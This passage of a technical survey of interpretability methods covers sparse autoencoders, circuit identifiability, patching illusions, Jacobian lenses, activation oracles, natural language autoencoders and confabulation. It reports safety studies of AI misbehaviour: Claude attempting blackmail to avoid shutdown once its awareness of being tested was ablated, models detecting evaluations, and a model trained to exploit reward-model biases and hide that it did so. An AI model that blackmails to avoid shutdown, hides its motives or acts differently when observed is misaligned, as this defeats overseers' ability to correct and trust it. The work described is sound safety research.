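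A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To test each description, it used the description to predict whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it was narrower in larger models.

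A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. In Pythia-6.9B before training, one latent's strongest activations were all on the word "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Someone who saw only the label might think the network had a concept of teaching.

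Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would reveal the difference. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, whereas latents from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many words and still fitted their labels. So the SAEs found something that training had produced, but the average interpretability score did not reflect it.

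Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder at random values, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's answers, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

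The third version is only partly random, because training could move each direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). That limit leaves plenty of room for learning, since a direction can meet it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to the starting point. The versions with completely fixed parts are therefore the cleaner comparison.

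Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, in 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs exactly the right number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. In the easier case where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK found 3 features out of 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore did not show that an SAE had recovered the features.

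The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the results. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network. If none of 100 copies does, $p$ is about 0.01.

Some familiar findings look weaker under this test. Probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names, a result that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of an internal world model. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates.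 That fell to about 38 percent after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the trained layers add information about location, but much of the model's geographical information is already in its embeddings.

A random baseline can show that training the layers was not needed to make some information available, but it can't show that a layer lacks that information. Different baselines also measure different things. Randomising a single layer shows what that layer contributes, while shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by chance. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers report how much an explanation varies with the data and random seed, and whether other explanations fit equally well. It concedes that beating random networks is a low bar. A method can do so and still pick the wrong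 explanation of a trained network.

### Many circuits that fit equally well

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

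They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. For example, an algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. Méloux and colleagues took these two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value with its value from another input, both in the algorithm and in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This is activation patching with an explicit prediction,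 and the share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms reached 100 percent, with a total of 159 different matches between their steps and groups of neurons.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. But networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

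These totals overstate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits that differ by a single neuron count as two. Still, some of the explanations involve different algorithms, and preferring the simplest one did not narrow the explanations down to one.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change one behaviour may be able to use any circuit that allows the change. That isn't enough for a safety researcher who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation, because explanations that agree on every tested input may give different predictions for a new one.

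### When removing a part changes nothing

The smallest example of this problem has two internal parts, $A$ and $B$. Let the input $X$ be 0 or 1, let $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and let the output be $A$ OR $B$. If a researcher ablates $A$ by setting it to 0, $B$ still copies the input, so the output doesn't change. The same is true if the researcher ablates only $B$. A researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, but ablating both makes the output 0 for every input.

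The usual circuit test has the opposite fault and accepts too much. A circuit of $A$ alone reproduces the output perfectly, as does a circuit of $B$ alone or of both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and nothing in the system could break it. What does separate the three is to set one part to 1 while the input is 0:

| Intervention, with input 0 | Real output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from both |
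|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts is right in every row. This works because the person designing the interventions already knows where the two paths are. In a language model, finding them is the hard part. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but ablating every pair of them would take 10,296 experiments.

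Language models can also compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. Both paths in the OR gate are always active, but in a language model a backup may become active only after an ablation, as the backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects do. McGrath and colleagues described this in large models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 more than usual when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1. If the later head were held at its original activation, the score would fall by the full 3, but the test would no longer show what the model does when it loses the first head. A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does little in normal use.

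### When patching works for the wrong reason

Patching can also fail in the other direction and give a part credit for work it doesn't do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

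Next, we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. The difference between the two runs along this direction comes entirely from the first unit, and the patch adds part of it to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

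This illusion can readily arise in feed-forward layers, because much of their neurons' activity doesn't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the model's eighth layer, on the indirect-object task, where "Mary" is the right name and "John" the repeated one. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. They patched in activity from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model favour "John" over "Mary".

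Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Yet patching the entire feed-forward layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores. If the rest had been carrying the information, the effect should have survived, but it fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check easily, with an effect of 140.7 percent before and 127.5 percent after. (Above 100 percent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

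In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Patching along the suspect direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they take as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

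Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the toy network and find that the third unit fails it, even though the network uses that unit to produce its output. Only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ of the unit's direction affects the output, and they calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they use a vector shorter than one, while the patching formula assumes a length of one. With the correct length, the result is 5. Patching along the part of the illusory direction that affects the output also gives 5, because in a network with a single output these parts always lie along the same direction. The check therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about it, though not for the reason they give.

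Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. A dormant path is a real discovery if the aim is to map every way of controlling the output. But the result from patching the whole layer is evidence against the claim that the layer passes on the order of the names in ordinary text, whatever one calls the direction.

### What predictions and full-model tests can settle

Some explanations fail because researchers fitted them to only a few examples. Testing predictions on new inputs can expose this, and the most useful inputs are those on which rival explanations disagree. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes on long lists before anyone had looked for them. But predicting outputs can't always distinguish between rival explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, and all 85 circuits give the right output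 for each one.

An explanation built on a transcoder may also describe only the transcoder and not the model, so it matters that Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in Haiku itself. Even a test in the full model can still be misled by backup and dormant paths, especially if the intervention uses activations that ordinary text would never produce.

### Testbeds with known answers

The most direct way to check a method is to use it on a model whose inner workings are already known. Until recently, such models were mostly artificial networks that did not process natural language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came closer to a real language model by training a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active keep their values on any token. The layer's output is therefore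 exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could correctly tell whether that neuron was active in a passage 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

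The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with the correct sparsity and number of latents. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's directions matched better even though it had to predict the layer's output from the input, while the SAE was given the output itself. Many sets of directions can rebuild the same outputs, and having to reproduce the computation as well rules some of them out.

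The testbed favours transcoders, which have almost the same design as its feed-forward layers. The advantage persisted when Korznikov and colleagues changed the transcoder's sparsity or its rule for choosing active latents, so an exact match in design does not explain it. But 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even under nearly ideal conditions the better method was well short of recovering the model's own units.

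To test superposition with the same model, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew 80 percent of its associations from about 150 sparse neurons, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time. This shows that squeezing many features into a small layer can produce polysemantic neurons. Cammarata's small image networks learned broader categories instead, but their features weren't fixed in advance, whereas this layer had to copy a larger one.

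Knowing a model's units does not reveal its circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the researchers still had to use ablation to find the neurons behind "eat". They found 11 that together preserved 95 percent of the word's probability. With those 11 removed, the model kept a fifth of that probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to preserve 95 percent. These circuits are small and readable, but there are no known correct circuits to check them against, and ablation can miss the same things here as in any other model.

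## Translating activations into words

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs give researchers components that still need labels, and the labels can be wrong. Several methods skip the labelling and turn an activation directly into words. The simplest multiply the activation by a matrix and return a ranked list of tokens, while the most elaborate train a second language model to describe it. People find this output much easier to read than a list of latents, so they are also more likely to believe it.

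### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can apply the matrix to the stream after an earlier layer too. This method, the logit lens, dates from 2020:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at one position after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The scores show which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

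*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layer 15 and some layers above it, the top tokens are tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent a concept along the same directions as the last layer. When they don't, its output can be gibberish. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens adds a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. This makes it better at predicting the output but less suited to finding the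 intermediate steps. If an activation represents a spider and the model will go on to answer "eight", training pushes the map to return "eight" rather than "spider".

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way. Anthropic published their alternative, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in July. It measures what an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

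Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer stream at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts that resembled the model's training text:

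$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The averaged matrix stands in for all the remaining layers. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the usual unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank every token in the vocabulary.

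A stream with two entries shows what the extra matrix does. Suppose the unembedding reads the score of "the" from the first entry and the score of "spider" from the second, but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first entry. Later layers then move it across, by subtracting the first entry from itself and adding it to the second. For the activation $(2, 0)$, the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian of the later layers is

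$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the J-lens reverses the two scores and puts "spider" first (ignoring normalization).

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept with how the model is using it in that prompt. Strengthening "spider" may also make "eight" more likely in a question about legs, or "web" in a question about animal homes. Averaging over many unrelated prompts shrinks these effects but keeps the tendency to say "spider". On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows anything relevant.

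### Changing an unspoken step

Each token has its own J-lens direction, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$, so researchers can also use the lens to edit activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens at middle layers. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position. If the coordinates had been 3 and 0.5, for example, the new activation would be

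$$\tilde{h} = h - 2.5\,v_{\text{spider}} + 2.5\,v_{\text{ant}}.$$

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

If the swap works only because the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8", then swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. Neel Nanda found this convincing in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. But with a J-lens that he and two colleagues built for the open model Qwen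 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined.

Other tasks don't depend on these directions. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations on the question that followed. When the question asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. The model must therefore also represent the language in some other form, which the swap doesn't change and which is enough for writing the next word.

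Ablation produced a similar split. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On school mathematics problems, ablation harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that the model could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

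The most striking ablation used a safety test in which Claude can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71 percent of runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda is more cautious about this result because removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write it. What the model writes about being tested affects what it does next, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of an unspoken belief from the effect of writing it down. He still expects some of the effect of unspoken belief to be real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it didn't mention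 a test.

### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from so few directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 percent of its variance. Most SAE latents also point outside the J-space, and many of those concern syntax and similar bookkeeping.

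The small part inside the J-space has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations, rather than using the lens, to derive a direction for the unspoken step. They then split that direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time. Swapping the outside part, which carried most of the variance, did so 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when they also held the J-space part fixed. This is good evidence about multi-step questions, but little evidence about the many computations that need no unspoken word.

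Counting characters is one of those computations. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at roughly the right width. While it was doing this, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone relying on the lens would have missed the counting behind the line breaks. They warn that a harmful behaviour could escape notice in the same way if training had made it automatic.

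The lens is also limited by the model's vocabulary, because it has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions planted in a model's input, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear on ambiguous sentences. Claude might have a similar concept but no single token for it. The list of tokens also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe an animal with eight legs or eight animals.

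In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix is too crude an approximation that far from the output. Some readings in later layers make no sense either, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

Nanda thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and he expects it to miss concepts and give false positives. It takes little compute to build, since the paper's own tests, as he notes, show that averaging over ten prompts works almost as well as averaging over a thousand. In a comment on his review, a reader reported using a J-lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set in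 advance.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because the author, a self-described beginner, used very small, old models on which the logit lens works unusually well, and the J-lens isn't meant to recover the next token. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, which is closer to its purpose.

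The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of that theory's developers, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. But Nanda wrote that it didn't much change his view on whether models are conscious.

### Asking questions about an activation

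A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. One demonstration used a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word, in this case "tree", without saying it. Given that model's activations, the oracle revealed both the aim of the game and the word.

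Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. Some questions are about conversations in which an instruction determines the answer, and others ask the oracle to classify a text. The oracle is also trained to predict the tokens before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training improved results, including on tasks unlike those in the training data. But nobody has answers to train on for the questions that matter most in practice, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested.

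Correct answers are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If the text contained hints about leaves and branches, a competent language model could guess "tree" even if the activation didn't represent the word. The researchers also identify flaws in the standard training data and recommend giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once.

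Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When one query concerned a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently explained the model's answer with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. They had used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. More generally, they note that a question hints at the expected answer, and an oracle can build a plausible reply around the hint without relying on the activation.

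### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $z$ is the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimizes

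$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right].$$

This is the same as an SAE's reconstruction error, except that the activation is reconstructed from text instead of a list of latents. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}_0$, where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

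The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because words are discrete and gradients can't pass through its choice of them. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this step the fraction was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

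The most persuasive example comes from a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so they suspected a fault in the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The faulty data is also evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

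Descriptions of unspoken beliefs are harder to check. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, NLA descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being evaluated on 26 percent of problems, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were within the noise. In the blackmail test, however, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even when the model wrote about being evaluated, descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark didn't mention an evaluation.

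### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find out why a model misbehaves. Researchers planted a motive in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It learned habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind these habits.

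According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the target model's training data. Those without an NLA succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

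That is a large improvement, but at least 85 percent of attempts still failed. The result also depended on choosing a suitable layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The tool also did not help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it too had learned from the documents about the Oxford study, which makes the result even harder to interpret. When a description mentions reward-model bias, that information may come from the activation, or the verbalizer may have recognized a suspicious recipe and filled in the rest from its training. An auditor might not care which, since either reveals the motive. But the second would be poor evidence about what the target was computing when it added the chocolate.

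### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

Training measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so a description can be rewarded even if it is false. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

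A false statement in an NLA description can still carry useful information. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. The mistake probably does little harm to the reconstruction, because the name still identifies the subject as Korean royal history. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, reconstruction worsened most on average for true statements, less for false but related ones, and least for unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false statements.

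One description of the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which the researchers had reused from the study of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", although the prompt contained nothing like it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study from the MATS research programme, found that, for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of statements about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. More training did not lower the rate of false statements. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

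These checks work because a researcher can compare a statement about the text with the text itself. Researchers have no equivalent reference for statements about the model's reasoning, so a description can be accurate about the subject and still misrepresent the computation.

The MATS researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start of training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, first adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. They then asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. The NLA that started from these summaries explained 68 percent of the variance, even though a Claude model judged only 0.7 percent of its statements plausible. An NLA that started from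 normal summaries explained 70 percent.

The normal NLA did not do well either. During reinforcement learning, its share of plausible statements fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent while its reconstructions improved. Both NLAs used a small Qwen model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own setup, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. But that NLA explained only 61 percent of the variance, less than either Qwen NLA, so variance explained is a poor guide to accuracy even between NLAs.

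One likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work found that the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. When the MATS researchers trained an NLA on summaries cut down to that paragraph, it still explained 67 percent of the variance.

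## What confabulation is

A confabulation is a fluent, confident statement that the model has no basis for and does not mark as doubtful. The natural language autoencoder confabulated when it quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in its source text, and language models often make up specific details in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

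### Why some authors avoid "hallucination"

Most people call such answers hallucinations. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. Confabulation, which occurs in dementia and after some brain injuries, means producing false details without recognizing them as false or intending to deceive. They think "confabulation" describes a model's errors better, although they concede that fewer people know the word.

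"Confabulation" has some of the same drawbacks as "hallucination". A footnote in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. But "confabulation" also comes from the study of human patients. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that patients and models behave alike, in that both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

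A better reason to change the word is that "hallucination" covers too much. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by an Oxford research group, notes that the word now includes almost every kind of error and there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all. This matters for interpretability because researchers who look for the internal signature of hallucination assume that these errors have something in common inside the model.

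"Confabulation" can be just as broad. NIST uses it for any false content a system presents confidently, and also for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. Under this definition, a popular myth the model learned from the web and an invented birthday are both confabulations. That makes sense in a guide to managing risk, since either error can mislead a doctor, but it is less helpful to someone building a detector.

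Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary in their sense if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to pick each token. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly named the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D, although the instructions were identical. They exclude errors learned from false data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because they think these have different causes.

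A single answer can't show whether it is arbitrary, because that depends on what other answers the model could have given. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) always had the software pick the most probable token. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, the small model Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong man instead of Rod Steiger. With this setting, it would name the same man every time, and only random sampling could show whether it might also have given other names.

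An answer can also be baseless without being arbitrary. For example, a model that gave 1 January for every birthday it didn't know would be consistent. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, and inconsistency between samples as the result. On that view, inconsistency is a symptom that some confabulations may lack.

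### One question, five answers

The sotorasib question shows how confabulation differs from related concepts. In this invented example, the model only has to get the final letter of the protein's name right. The percentages are the probabilities it gives to three candidates just before it writes that letter.

| What happens | G12C (right) | G12D | G12V | Answer written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 40% | 35% | 25% | G12D |
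| Lucky guess | 40% | 35% | 25% | G12C |
| Slip | 96% | 3% | 1% | G12D |
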